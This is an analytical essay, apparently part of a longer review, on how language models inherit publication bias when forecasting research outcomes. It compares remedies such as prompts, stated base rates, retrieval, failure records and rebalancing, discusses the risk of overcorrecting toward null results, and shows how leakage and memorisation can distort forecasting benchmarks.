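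The researchers didn't test this request as a remedy, and its wording would have to change before it could be used as one. The request defined a null as a default assumption that a study tries to reject. A model can satisfy that definition by putting "no" into any sentence, and the researchers didn't count these formal nulls in scientists' papers.

A prediction of no effect is useful only if it comes with a reason to expect none. In one of the paper's examples, some studies found that gut bacteria shorten fruit flies' lives, some that they extend them, and some that they make no difference. Gemma 3 12B proposed that the bacteria have no effect on lifespan once flies with and without them take in the same nutrients. The authors had predicted something else, but a laboratory could test this hypothesis. Asking for "a hypothesis in which the expected effect is absent, and the mechanism that would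 make it absent" might produce more hypotheses like it.

It is uncertain whether a model would propose null hypotheses for the right papers. Among papers for which at least one model had proposed a null without being asked to, the authors had proposed one in about 4%, compared with 0.8% overall. The models' rare nulls therefore contain some information about where scientists expect no effect. A prompt that demands a null for every paper removes that information, unless the model also gives a probability for each null.

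More background doesn't seem to help. Bao and colleagues took 10,000 papers and gave models either a short context and question, the paper's introduction, or the introduction with its review of related work. They first removed sentences that resembled the paper's hypotheses. The table shows the percentage of papers for which each source proposed a null.

| Source | Context and question | Introduction | Introduction and related work |
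|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The 0.52% for Gemma 3 12B was the highest rate of any model with any input, and its increase was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Deep Research, which could search the web, proposed a null for one paper in 10,000 each time. The pattern was similar for 10,000 journal articles from 2026. Their authors proposed a null in about 1% of cases, and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

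These results are less discouraging than they look. An introduction usually explains why the authors expect an effect, so including more of it only adds evidence of the same kind. Nobody told Deep Research to look for failed studies, either. The experiment shows that access to the literature doesn't by itself make a model propose nulls, but it didn't test the effect of giving the model null results directly.

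### Stating the base rate

Cho and Koshiyama found no bias on the 15 questions that stated the relevant probability. In one, a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants, and in another an investor funds 10% of proposals.

But these questions ask only for the number itself. Someone forecasting an experiment has to combine a base rate with details of the case, which takes more steps:

1. Decide whether the experiment belongs to the population that the rate describes.
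2. Judge how much more common its details are among successes than among failures.
3. Multiply the base-rate odds by that ratio and turn the result back into a probability.

With a base rate of 44%, the odds of success are 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. If an experiment has features that are twice as common among successes as among failures, the odds double and the probability of success rises to 61%. If the features are half as common among successes, the probability falls to 28%. A model that only repeats the base rate gives 44% in both cases.

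OptimismBench tests something close to the second step. Cho and Koshiyama gave models versions of a scenario with progressively stronger evidence, so the probability should have kept moving in one direction. In English, five models moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. The same models did better on the simpler rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone, breaking it at most 10% of the time. Some of the wrong moves may be noise, since a model gives slightly different answers each time. Even so, models that can repeat a probability perfectly are much less reliable when they have to adjust one.

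A user could therefore have the model estimate only the ratio in the second step and have a program apply the base rate. Unlike the correction formula, this method doesn't require knowing what base rate the model has absorbed. It would need testing, because a model's ratios might be no better than its probabilities.

The accuracy of a stated base rate also depends on its source. A model that uses a stated rate of 44% would probably use 96%, the success rate in ordinary psychology papers, just as readily, so a user who supplied that figure would put the publication bias back into the forecast.

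### Why retrieval can repeat the filter

Many AI research tools use retrieval, meaning they search the literature and place what they find in the prompt. Retrieval can supply facts that no warning or base rate contains. But it draws on the same selectively published literature as the training text, and the search can introduce further selection bias.

Consider an invented treatment that researchers have tested in 40 studies.

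| Stage | Positive studies | Null studies | Null share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers ran | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Journals published | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| The abstract gives the main result | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| The search returned | 8 | 2 | 20% |

Three quarters of the studies had null results, but only a fifth of those in the prompt did. The third row reflects the habit of leaving null results out of abstracts, which Briggs and colleagues documented. Chauhan cites a similar warning from Duyx and colleagues that searches miss negative findings when authors omit them from the title, abstract and keywords.

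The last row depends on how the search works. A typical system converts the query and each abstract into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the abstracts closest to the query. Chauhan argues that a query built around a hypothesis will usually be closer to a supportive abstract than to a record of a null result, because the null record may use different language. This is plausible when the null result is reported in a paper about something else, but less obvious for a direct test, since "the drug did not lower blood pressure" shares nearly all its words with "does the drug lower blood pressure?" Chauhan doesn't measure the effect, and it may differ a lot between search systems.

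Instructions can recover some of these losses. An agent told to search for "no effect" and "failed to replicate" might find the other three nulls with informative abstracts, raising the null share from 20% to 38%. If it also read full papers and found every published study, the share would reach 50%. The remaining 20 null studies are unpublished, so no journal search would find them, though a trial registry might at least show that they were started.

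Models don't reliably fill such gaps from memory. In a study that Chauhan describes, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had otherwise raised concern. None mentioned a retraction or a concern.

### Ego depletion with and without the failed replication

In Chauhan's ego-depletion example, an AI research system that retrieves only the older, supportive papers can write a plausible research proposal. An automated reviewer may then reward the proposal for its novelty and citations. If the search also returns the failed multi-laboratory replication, the system should rate the effect as much less likely to be real.

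How much the model's confidence falls depends on how it interprets the older papers. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the effect is real and retrieves five positive experiments, each with a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. Taken at face value, each experiment multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.05, or 10, and all five multiply them by 100,000. If the replication had 95% power and the same 5% false-positive rate, its null result multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, or one nineteenth.

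Now suppose that null results are one-thirtieth as likely to be published as positive ones, as in psychology. If the effect is real, about 97% of the published experiments should be positive:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50/30) ≈ 0.97

If it isn't, 61% should still be positive:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/30) ≈ 0.61

Each published success therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.97/0.61, or about 1.6, and five successes multiply them by about 10. The replication keeps its full weight because its organisers registered it in advance and would have published either result.

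| Studies in the prompt | Probability of an effect, papers at face value | Probability of an effect, allowing for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Five positive experiments | 99.999% | 91% |
| The same five and the failed replication | 99.98% | 34% |

Adding the replication hardly affects a reader who takes every paper at face value, because it is one study against five. Knowing about publication bias alone still leaves the probability at 91%. Together they lower it much more. If researchers' flexible methods had raised the false-positive rate to 20%, the figures in the last column would be 61% and 8%.

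Language models don't do this calculation, and a model might well give a famous replication more weight than it gets in the first column. Chauhan offers the ego depletion example as an argument and didn't run it on a model. It is also an easy case, because current models have almost certainly read about the failed replication in training and would probably mention it without help. A failure recorded only in a registry or an obscure journal would be a harder test.

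### Shared records of failed routes

AI agents that run their own experiments produce many failures. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested a way to save these failures for the next agent. After an attempt fails, a separate "curator" agent examines the code and output and writes a short record of what the first agent tried, what happened and what to do instead.

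The curator also uses fixed lists to classify the failure, for example by whether the fault lay in the program or the method, whether the failure is local or general, and whether the evidence contradicts the idea or is inconclusive. This does some of the sorting that Lee wants for published failures. Before starting a new experiment, the next agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason.

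Wang first tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of scientific programming tasks.

| Attempt | Tasks solved | Length of notes |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 31.6% | – |
| New attempt without notes | 31.6% | – |
| New attempt with a record of one failure | 36.8% | 296 tokens |
| Three rounds with the raw code and output | 44.7% | 1,109 tokens |
| New attempt with one record of three failures | 47.4% | 795 tokens |

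Retrying without notes didn't help, so the records seem to have added something. But the percentages fit a set of 38 tasks. If that is the number, the model solved two more tasks with the record of one failure than with no record, and one more with the record of three failures than with the raw output. So the gain in accuracy is less clear than the saving in length.

The second experiment used equations that describe how shocks and waves interact in a fluid. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 first built up 58 records from related problems, 15 of successes and 43 of failures. Other agents then attempted three new problems. They solved none without the records, one with only the successes, and all three with either only the failures or the full set. On four problems involving a different set of equations, agents solved two with the records and none without them.

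In one case, an agent read a record about an instability, changed one component of its previous plan and rejected two other routes that the records had ruled out. It succeeded in its second round. Wang suggests that failures were more useful than successes because a method that works on one equation often breaks on a related one, and the failure records showed where.

Three problems are too few to establish this. There were also nearly three times as many failure records as success records, and each failure record recommended an alternative, so the agents that saw the failure records had more advice of every kind. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same amount of text and test the failure records with the recommendations removed.

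Most of these failures are also problems with methods, which Lee would call Type A, rather than findings that an effect is absent. *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, discussed earlier, provides stronger evidence that supplied results can improve forecasts. In that paper, Claude Opus 5 was much better at ranking new experiments when it was given the results of past ones. But the biology benchmark by Igoe and colleagues showed that supplied results don't always produce good probabilities.

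### When instructions are enough

The main advantage of instructions is that a user can fit them to the question. A funder could state a base rate of 44% for the main hypothesis of a psychology experiment and 36% for a single outcome in a registered economics trial, then change either figure when someone publishes a better count. A model trained towards one of those rates might apply it in the wrong field. Instructions also take almost no effort to write, and deleting them restores the model's original behaviour.

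For the same reason, they are easy to lose. An automated research system may use one model to propose hypotheses, another to search and a third to judge, and a warning given to the first doesn't reach the others. Supplied evidence also has to fit in the prompt. Wang keeps each record short so that an agent can read all 58. A collection of 100,000 would need a search step to choose among them, and that search could again favour some kinds of result.

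A well-sourced base rate may be enough for a forecast about a whole field, but a claim about one drug or theory requires the studies of that drug or theory. If researchers never wrote those studies up, rewording the prompt can't make up for their absence, and someone must obtain the missing results and add them to the prompt or the training data.

Instructions are at least easy to compare. Including or omitting each of the four interventions gives 16 prompts, so a test on 200 completed but unpublished studies would take only 3,200 model answers. This would show whether a warning still helps once the prompt contains a base rate, and whether either one makes a difference once the model has the relevant null results.

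## Overcorrection toward nulls and how to detect it

Overcorrection is a correction so strong that a model predicts absence more often than it occurs in the reference population. A model's scepticism is justified if the claims it doubts fail about as often as it predicts, so a low forecast alone doesn't show overcorrection. Lee cites an estimate that more than 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials never reach approval, so a model that gave a typical candidate an 8% chance of approval would be about right. The same forecast would be far too low for the chance that a typical late-stage cancer trial runs to completion, because most of those trials do.

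### Correcting a bias the model doesn't have

The easiest way to overcorrect is to remove more bias than the model absorbed. Suppose a model gives a psychology hypothesis a 90% chance of success. If it had fully absorbed the 96% success rate of ordinary papers, the base-rate correction to a 44% target would lower the forecast to 23%. But the model may also have read many papers about publication bias, or changed in post-training, and its implied base rate may be only 60%. In that case

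corrected odds = 9 × (0.44/0.56) / (0.60/0.40) ≈ 4.7

which is a probability of about 82%. This model's odds should roughly halve. Anyone who assumes the full 96% divides them by 30 instead, which is 16 times too strong.

Suppose 440 of 1,000 hypotheses hold up. The model assigns a 90% probability to 400 of the 1,000, and 330 of those hold up. It assigns 30% to the other 600, and 110 of those hold up.

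| Forecasts | Group of 400 | Group of 600 | Average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 90% | 30% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Corrected from 60% | 82% | 18% | 44% | 0.15 |
| Corrected from 96% | 23% | 1% | 10% | 0.31 |
| 44% for everything | 44% | 44% | 44% | 0.25 |

The right correction reduces the error a little. The wrong one nearly doubles it, making the model less accurate than a constant forecast even though it ranks the hypotheses exactly as well as before. To avoid guessing the implied base rate, a developer can collect a few hundred studies with known outcomes from the target population and find the shift in odds that fits them best.

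### How each remedy can overshoot

The figure of 30 copies of each psychology null is based on the assumption that a model predicts success as often as journals report it. If the model has already learned to discount published claims, the copies would make it discount them twice. For example, if it started with a 40% probability of a null and the copies multiplied the odds by 30, the probability would rise to 95%. Two copies would raise it to 57%, close to the 56% target.

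False synthetic nulls do more local damage. In the earlier example, five invented studies lowered the forecast for a real effect of messages to parents from 90% to 2%. A developer who checked only the average forecast for education research might miss this, because one wrong forecast barely changes the average.

Fine-tuning can overcorrect if the reward favours one answer. Suppose a developer makes up for the shortage of nulls by giving a model 1 point for correctly answering "effect" and 5 points for correctly answering "no effect". If the model's forecast probability of an effect is p, its expected score is p for "effect" and 5(1 − p) for "no effect", so "no effect" scores higher whenever p is below 5/6, or about 83%. Even the well-corrected model's highest forecast on the 1,000 hypotheses above is 82%, so it would answer "no effect" to all of them, including the 440 where the effect is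 real.

Scoring the model's stated probability f with the Brier score removes that incentive. The expected penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which is smallest when f = p. But this doesn't help if the training set contains too many nulls, since the model would then learn the wrong base rate. More failures aren't always better for accuracy either: once Toniato and colleagues had plenty of successful reactions, fine-tuning on those alone beat reinforcement learning on successes and failures.

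Instructions can overshoot when people give the same warning to models that lean in different directions. Cho and Koshiyama's warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already scored as pessimistic without it. Sonnet's estimates averaged about 43 for good outcomes and 49 for bad ones. If the warning lowered Sonnet's average for good outcomes by 3.6 points and didn't change its average for bad ones, its Skew would go from −7.7 to −11.3. This is an inference, because nobody reports giving Sonnet the warning. It is also unknown whether 43 was already too low.

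The sign of a model's Skew can also depend on the kind of question. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, every model had a positive Skew when rating the significance of opportunities and risks, but six of the seven had a negative Skew when recommending for or against acting. Skew is a poor measure of optimism, but this reversal is a reason not to assume that a warning tuned on one kind of question will suit another.

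Forecasts of real events give better evidence of pessimism. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (November 2026) audited four models' forecasts for 675 late-stage cancer trials, 75% of which ran to completion. The models' average forecasts were lower, ranging from 66% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71% for GPT-5.5. A warning that AI systems expect too much success would presumably have made all four less accurate on average.

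### What rebalancing does to medical risk models

Medical statisticians have studied methods similar to upsampling and synthetic counterexamples. When few patients in a dataset have a disease, developers of risk models often rebalance the data until half the patients have it. They can remove records of healthy patients, duplicate records of sick ones, or create artificial sick patients by blending the characteristics of real ones. The last method is called SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique).

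*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested all three on data from women with ovarian tumours. The training set had 2,695 women, 518 of them with cancer. Rebalancing made almost no difference to discrimination, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. But the predicted risks, which had been about right on average, became far too high. The calibration figures imply that the rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5.

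We would expect an error of this size from the base rates. The training set had 2,177 women without cancer and 518 with it, so making the groups equal multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by 2,177/518, or about 4.2. A woman with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of about 51%. Rebalancing helped the models catch more cancers at the usual 50% cutoff, but lowering the cutoff on the original model worked about as well.

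Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found the same pattern in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and several types of model. None of the three methods improved discrimination. AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and Brier scores worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

These results don't count against upsampling nulls in general. The hospital data started with the right base rate, and rebalancing moved the models away from it, whereas the published record starts with the wrong one. But the results do show that an equal mix of nulls and successes suits only a field in which half of the studies find nothing. It would make a model too pessimistic about a field in which three quarters succeed.

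Developers may not be able to undo the damage afterwards. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* also found that models trained on rebalanced data were very poorly calibrated, and that adjusting their predictions with a formula generally gave better results. But *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025) found that recalibration did not always repair the error. By analogy, overcorrection in a language model's weights may be harder to remove than a bad instruction, which a user can delete.

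Overcorrection is also easy to miss. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies, and none of them reported a measure of calibration.

### Corrections that underestimate real effects

Meta-analysis, which combines studies of the same question into one estimate, has its own corrections for missing null results. Researchers can test these corrections on simulated studies, where they know the true effect. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) compared eleven methods this way. Some, such as the p-curve, corrected too little. Two, p-uniform* and MAIVE, corrected too much or gave unstable answers when the true effect varied between studies.

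One common method, PET, plots each study's effect against its standard error, fits a straight line, and takes the effect where the standard error is zero as its estimate. This is meant to correct for small studies having inflated results because only those that happen to find large effects get published. But small studies sometimes have larger true effects, for example because their treatment is more intensive. Suppose journals publish everything, and large studies with a standard error of 0.05 find an effect of 0.20, while an equal number of small ones with a standard error of 0.20 find 0.35. The average effect is 0.275, but PET estimates 0.15. *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020) found this kind of overcorrection in PET-PEESE, a method built on PET, when effect size and standard error rose together.

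P-hacking, or trying analyses until one is significant, can also lead to underestimates. *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (Replication Index, 2025) found in simulations that it lowered the estimates of every correction method by 0.1 to 0.2 SD. One likely reason is that p-hacking produces many barely significant results, which several methods treat as a sign of a weak effect.

Different corrections of the same studies can disagree even about the direction of an effect. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* examined experiments on whether subtle cues change people's behaviour. The uncorrected effect was 0.64 SD. Only two correction methods passed the paper's own reliability check. PET changed the estimate to −0.71 SD, which would mean that the cues backfire, while a method that models the publication filter directly gave 0.30 SD.

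Leaving publication bias uncorrected is also risky. According to R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, the uncorrected average outperforms every correction when there is no publication bias, but its false-positive rate approaches 100% when there is. The right choice depends on how strong the bias is, which is hard to estimate from a few published studies.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, set the strength by assumption instead. They choose a number η for how many times likelier a significant result in the expected direction is to reach print, and multiply the weight of every other study by η. This is much like upsampling nulls, and it can overshoot in the same way. Take eight significant studies that average 0.60 and two others that average 0.10, all of the same size:

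| Assumed η | Weighted average effect |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.16 |

If the true figure is 5, assuming 30 halves the estimate.

Even so, Li and colleagues recommend correcting by default, because doing so gave better-calibrated forecasts in their simulations. They also describe a study by Kvarven and colleagues that compared meta-analyses with large replications on 15 psychology topics. The meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large, and three standard corrections hardly narrowed the gap, so undercorrection was the bigger problem there. The strength of the bias also varies by field. A review of many meta-analyses found it generally mild but much more severe in developmental psychology, though only five of the meta-analyses came from that field.

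### The cost of always predicting zero

The most extreme overcorrection toward nulls is to forecast zero for every effect, which Vivalt included as a benchmark. On the economics papers released from May 2026 on, this benchmark had a mean squared error of 0.040, nearly double the 0.021 of GPT-6 Astra, the best model.

The same data give a rough idea of what milder scepticism would cost. If a developer multiplies every forecast f by a constant c and the results are y, the mean squared error is

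c² × mean(f²) − 2c × mean(fy) + mean(y²)

Vivalt reports errors of 0.0162 for GPT-6 Astra (c = 1) and 0.0255 for always predicting zero (c = 0), with each question weighted equally. The slope of 0.86 between forecasts and results provides the remaining information, if the line predicts results from forecasts and passes through zero.

| Forecasts multiplied by | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.0162 |
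| 0.86 | 0.0159 |
| 0.50 | 0.0176 |
| 0.33 | 0.0195 |
| 0 | 0.0255 |

Reducing the forecasts by the ideal amount lowers the error by less than 2%. If a developer read that published effects are three times too large and cut every forecast to a third, the error would rise by about a fifth. Lower forecasts would score better if the sample included trials that researchers dropped after finding no effect.

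A model can also express doubt by giving a wider range instead of a lower estimate. Vivalt asked six models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of them, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges tended to come with larger errors. Someone worried about exaggerated effects could use the ranges to decide which forecasts to distrust instead of lowering every forecast.

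### Missed effects and false leads

How much overcorrection matters depends on the decision. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain that a cutoff implies how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each necessary one. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10%, for example, accepts up to nine. In general, acting on forecasts above t implies that the harm of acting on a false lead is t/(1 − t) times the benefit of acting on a real effect.

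Two hypothetical laboratories choose which of the 1,000 hypotheses from the earlier example to test. The first uses robots to run cheap tests and tries any hypothesis with a forecast above 10%, so a false lead sets it back one ninth of the value of a real effect. The second runs expensive trials and requires a forecast above 85%, so a false lead sets it back nearly six times that value. The table shows each laboratory's net gain, measured in real effects.

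| Forecasts | Cheap tests | Expensive trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +378 | −67 |
| Corrected from 60% | +378 | 0 |
| Corrected from 96% | +322 | 0 |

Overcorrection makes the first laboratory miss 110 real effects, because it skips the 600 hypotheses that now have a 1% forecast. It does not hurt the second laboratory, which would have run no trials under the right correction either. The second laboratory loses only if it uses the uncorrected forecasts, which lead it to run 400 trials that aren't worth their price.

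Wrongly dismissed hypotheses are also harder to discover than false leads, which fail when somebody tests them. A hypothesis that the model dismisses usually goes untested, so the laboratory never learns what it missed and may conclude that the model is doing well. Testing a small random sample of the rejected hypotheses would reveal the problem. In the first laboratory, about 18% of the rejected hypotheses would hold up, compared with the 1% that the model predicted.

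### A test that can tell the difference

To detect overcorrection, researchers need to test a model on studies of real effects as well as studies with null results. If the test includes only null results, a model that always predicts a null result gets a perfect score.

The two groups should match on field, method, date and prominence. If most of the real effects came from economics and most of the nulls from social psychology, a model could do well by recognising the field. The nulls must also come from high-powered studies. Suppose half of the hypotheses are true. With 95% power, only about 5% of null results miss a real effect, but with 50% power about a third do, and the test would penalise a model for correctly judging those effects to be real. Large replication projects are a good source of both groups, since about half of the papers that Tyner and colleagues retested held up.

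Researchers should report the forecasts separately for each group. Let a be the average forecast for real effects, b the average for nulls, and q the share of real effects in the reference population. If the forecasts are right on average for that population, then

qa + (1 − q)b = q

A total below q is a sign of overcorrection, and a total above it means that the model is still too optimistic. The gap between a and b shows how well the forecasts separate the two groups. Here are the figures for the earlier example, with q = 44%:

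| Forecasts | Real effects (a) | Nulls (b) | Gap | 0.44a + 0.56b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5 points | 54% |
| Corrected from 60% | 66% | 26% | 40 points | 44% |
| Corrected from 96% | 17% | 4% | 13 points | 10% |

The last row has the lowest forecasts for nulls, so it would look best to someone who checked only those, but it also gives real effects only a 17% chance. Even a good correction lowers the forecasts for real effects somewhat, so a lower value of *a* isn't a fault in itself.

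This method lets researchers test equal numbers of real effects and nulls and still judge the model against a population with a different mix, as long as the real effects and nulls in the test resemble those in the population. They should repeat the check within each field, because forecasts that are too high in one field can hide forecasts that are too low in another. With 200 studies in each group and a standard deviation of about 30 points in the forecasts, each group's average would have a standard error of about 2 points, which is precise enough to reveal serious overcorrection.

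### Leakage and recall

The cancer-trial audit shows how a test like this can go wrong even with real outcomes. The first problem is leakage, where information about the result gets into the question. When a trial ends, ClinicalTrials.gov replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, which can be mistaken for part of the design. A trial that stopped early usually has fewer patients than planned. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone ranked the trials with an AUC of 0.755, better than a conventional statistical model that used all the fields (0.716). Planned enrolment had no predictive value.

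The second problem is recall. When the models saw only the design of each trial, without its title or registry number, they could still give all eight digits of that number for 43% to 69% of the trials. They also recalled many outcomes, but not reliably. Of the trials that a model recalled as having stopped early, 30% to 53% had finished. These errors may account for some of the models' tendency to underpredict completion.

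A common safeguard is to check whether a model does equally well on trials whose results appeared recently. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* found that this check doesn't work, because a registry may post results long after the outcome is known. Opus 5.5 recognised 66% of trials with results posted in 2025 or later, almost as high a share as among older trials.

A better test uses outcomes that became final after a model's training data ended. The audit collected 136 trials whose outcomes became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, and withheld their enrolment figures.

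| Model | AUC, original 675 trials | AUC, 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Some of the fall may come from harder trials. Opus 5.5 could also have seen 93 of the later outcomes in training, but memory probably doesn't explain why it did better than GPT-5.5, because its lead was only 0.01 on those 93 trials and 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have seen. The 0.24 figure is imprecise because only nine of those 43 trials stopped early.

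A model that remembers which studies succeeded can give them high forecasts even if a remedy has made it far too pessimistic about new ones, so testing it on studies it remembers would hide the overcorrection. Remedies that add results to the training data can make this worse. If a developer upsamples the null results from a replication project and then tests the model on the same project, the model will appear to have learned which effects are absent. The test results must therefore be newer than both the original training text and the data used in the remedy. Registered Reports would suit this well, since researchers could collect the model's forecasts for accepted study plans and then wait for the results.

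### Lee's two experiments

Lee proposes two experiments but has not yet run either. The first is the forecasting test on completed clinical trials mentioned earlier, which is meant to detect inherited bias. Lee would measure AUC, examine the forecasts for failed trials, and compare phases of drug testing. Lee expects models to overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed.

That comparison must also include the successful trials. Even a perfectly calibrated model gives some failed trials a high forecast, because it can't predict exactly which ones will fail. In the example above, the well-corrected model gave failed trials an average forecast of 26%. To prevent leakage, researchers should also take every field from the first version of the registry record.

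The second experiment would put different records into the prompt and see which ones improve the forecasts:

| Condition | Records in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Related successful trials |
| C | Related failed trials |
| D | Both |
| E | Both, with the cause of each failure classified |

Lee expects B to do worse than A, D to do better than C, and E to do best. The experiment would also vary the number of failure records from 10 to 200. Because condition C gives a model only failures, increasing their number could show at what point the model overcorrects and its forecasts become too low.

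But AUC, the only measure Lee specifies for this experiment, can't show that. In the earlier example, AUC was 0.81 before correction, after the right correction, and after one that was far too strong. Adding the average forecast for each group would fix the problem without requiring more model answers.

Lee also suggests comparing medical fields to see whether models are more overoptimistic where publication bias is stronger. If they are, developers would have some basis for choosing a different correction in each field. Otherwise, scaling the correction to each field's publication bias would probably correct too much in some fields and too little in others.

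### Comparing all four remedies

Lee's second experiment covers only evidence in the prompt. Comparing all four remedies would require starting from the same partly trained open model and giving every version the same post-training. Each remedy would also need a control that resembles it but lacks the component that is supposed to make it work.

| Remedy | Control | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
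| Extra copies of real null results | Extra copies of an ordinary mix of papers from the same fields | Whether the nulls matter, or just more scientific text |
| Synthetic nulls about real claims | Synthetic nulls about imaginary treatments | Whether the model learned about those claims, or only to expect less |
| Fine-tuning on real outcomes | The same records with the outcomes shuffled | Whether the model learned more than the base rate |
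| Retrieved null results | Null results about unrelated treatments | Whether the model used the facts of the case |

The prompts should also include one with only a warning and one with only a stated base rate. Another version should leave the model unchanged and adjust its forecasts with the base-rate formula, fitted to studies with known outcomes. This adjustment takes almost no effort, so any remedy that doesn't outperform it is hard to justify.

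Researchers need to test each remedy at several strengths, such as 2, 8 and 30 copies of each null result. Otherwise, a comparison of 30 copies with a mild warning would mostly reflect the difference in strength. They could use a separate set of studies to find the strength at which each remedy brings the average forecast closest to the target, then compare Brier scores on the test set at those strengths. The remedies would then have roughly the same average forecast, and most of the remaining difference in scores would come from how well each version of the model separates real effects from absent ones.

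The experiment should include at least two starting models, one that forecasts too high and one that forecasts too low, because a remedy that helps the first could harm the second. Researchers should also report how quickly each remedy gets worse beyond its best strength. A developer in a field with few known outcomes can't tune the strength precisely, and might do better with a remedy that helps a little over a wide range of strengths than with one that works very well at 8 copies and badly at 15.
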